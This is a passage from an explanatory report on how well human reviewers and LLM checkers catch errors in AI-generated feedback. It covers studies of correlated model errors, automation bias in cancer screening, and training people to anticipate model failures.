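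Better models may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same tendency in newer models. They compared LLMs with Jev, a model that returns only a verdict and probabilities, on material that included chemistry answers and essays by language learners. When Jev made the errors it was most confident about, the LLMs gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM for a second judgement improved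 accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of these "errors" may only differ from unstated human marking conventions, but a teacher who shares those conventions would still have to correct them.

### Drafts without a flag

A reviewer who trusts the checker may also read unflagged drafts less carefully. Without the checker, the invented reviewer catches 60% of flawed drafts and so misses 28 of 70. The table is based on the assumption that, with the checker, this reviewer deals with every fault it correctly flags.

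| Checker's errors | Flawed drafts without a flag | Missed if reviewer still catches 60% of these | Missed if reviewer catches 30% | Missed if reviewer skips them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated with the first model's | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.36) | 28 | 11 | 20 | 28 |

When the models' errors are correlated, a reviewer who skips unflagged drafts misses as many faults as one with no checker. Even the 11 may be optimistic, because a fault that two models miss may also be unusually hard for a person to notice.

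The closest tests of this effect come from searches for cancer in mammograms. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 non-experts each examine 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. A computer message correctly flagged 20 of the cancers. Some participants saw a message only when the computer suspected cancer, while others also saw messages saying cancer was absent or unlikely. People relied too much on the computer in both cases, but they missed fewer cancers when it gave definite warnings and otherwise showed nothing. A feedback tool should therefore probably avoid labels such as "no problems found".

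In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people also missed many cancers when the computer's cue was wrong or absent. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes screening in which AI read the images first. The first reader had missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed. The second reader may have relied on the AI, or those 32 cancers may have been hard for anyone to find.

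*Is That Clear?* (2026) found a hint of something similar with text. Some people worked with a model that asked clarifying questions before producing a response with a planted fault. They reported the fault in 23% of responses when it was next to something the model had asked about, and in 37% when it was elsewhere. Perhaps they assumed that the question had settled the matter. Overall, however, they did not report significantly fewer faults than people who got no clarifying questions.

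### Teaching people where a model fails

Training is meant to improve the reviewer's own judgement instead. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from elementary mathematics to marketing. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

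After the training, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). But everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions again.

The training also made people less accurate on four subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, although it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. Stringham and colleagues think that people applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. A teacher who learns that a model is "good at loops" could make the same mistake and approve the false comment about the averaging function.

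It is less clear whether training improves decisions. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, similar teaching did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with an LLM's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can correctly distrust the model and still not know the answer. Their experiment measured only whether people could predict failures. A teacher who knows the subject has a better chance of correcting a suspected error, but neither experiment had teachers review feedback.

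Training also depends on finding patterns worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues look for patterns that cover a large share of the model's errors and on which the model is often wrong. The two most common errors in the Munich mock exam were good candidates. Together they made up 38% of the flawed messages. Each occurred on only one question, and GPT-4 made it in its feedback on roughly half the answers to that question. A short warning to reviewers could therefore have been very effective. The lecturers could also have put the warning in GPT-4's prompt, which might have prevented many of these errors.

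Such patterns may become harder to find as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five error-prone topics for GPT-3.5, covering 38% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11%. Learning that one topic would not help a reviewer find the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.
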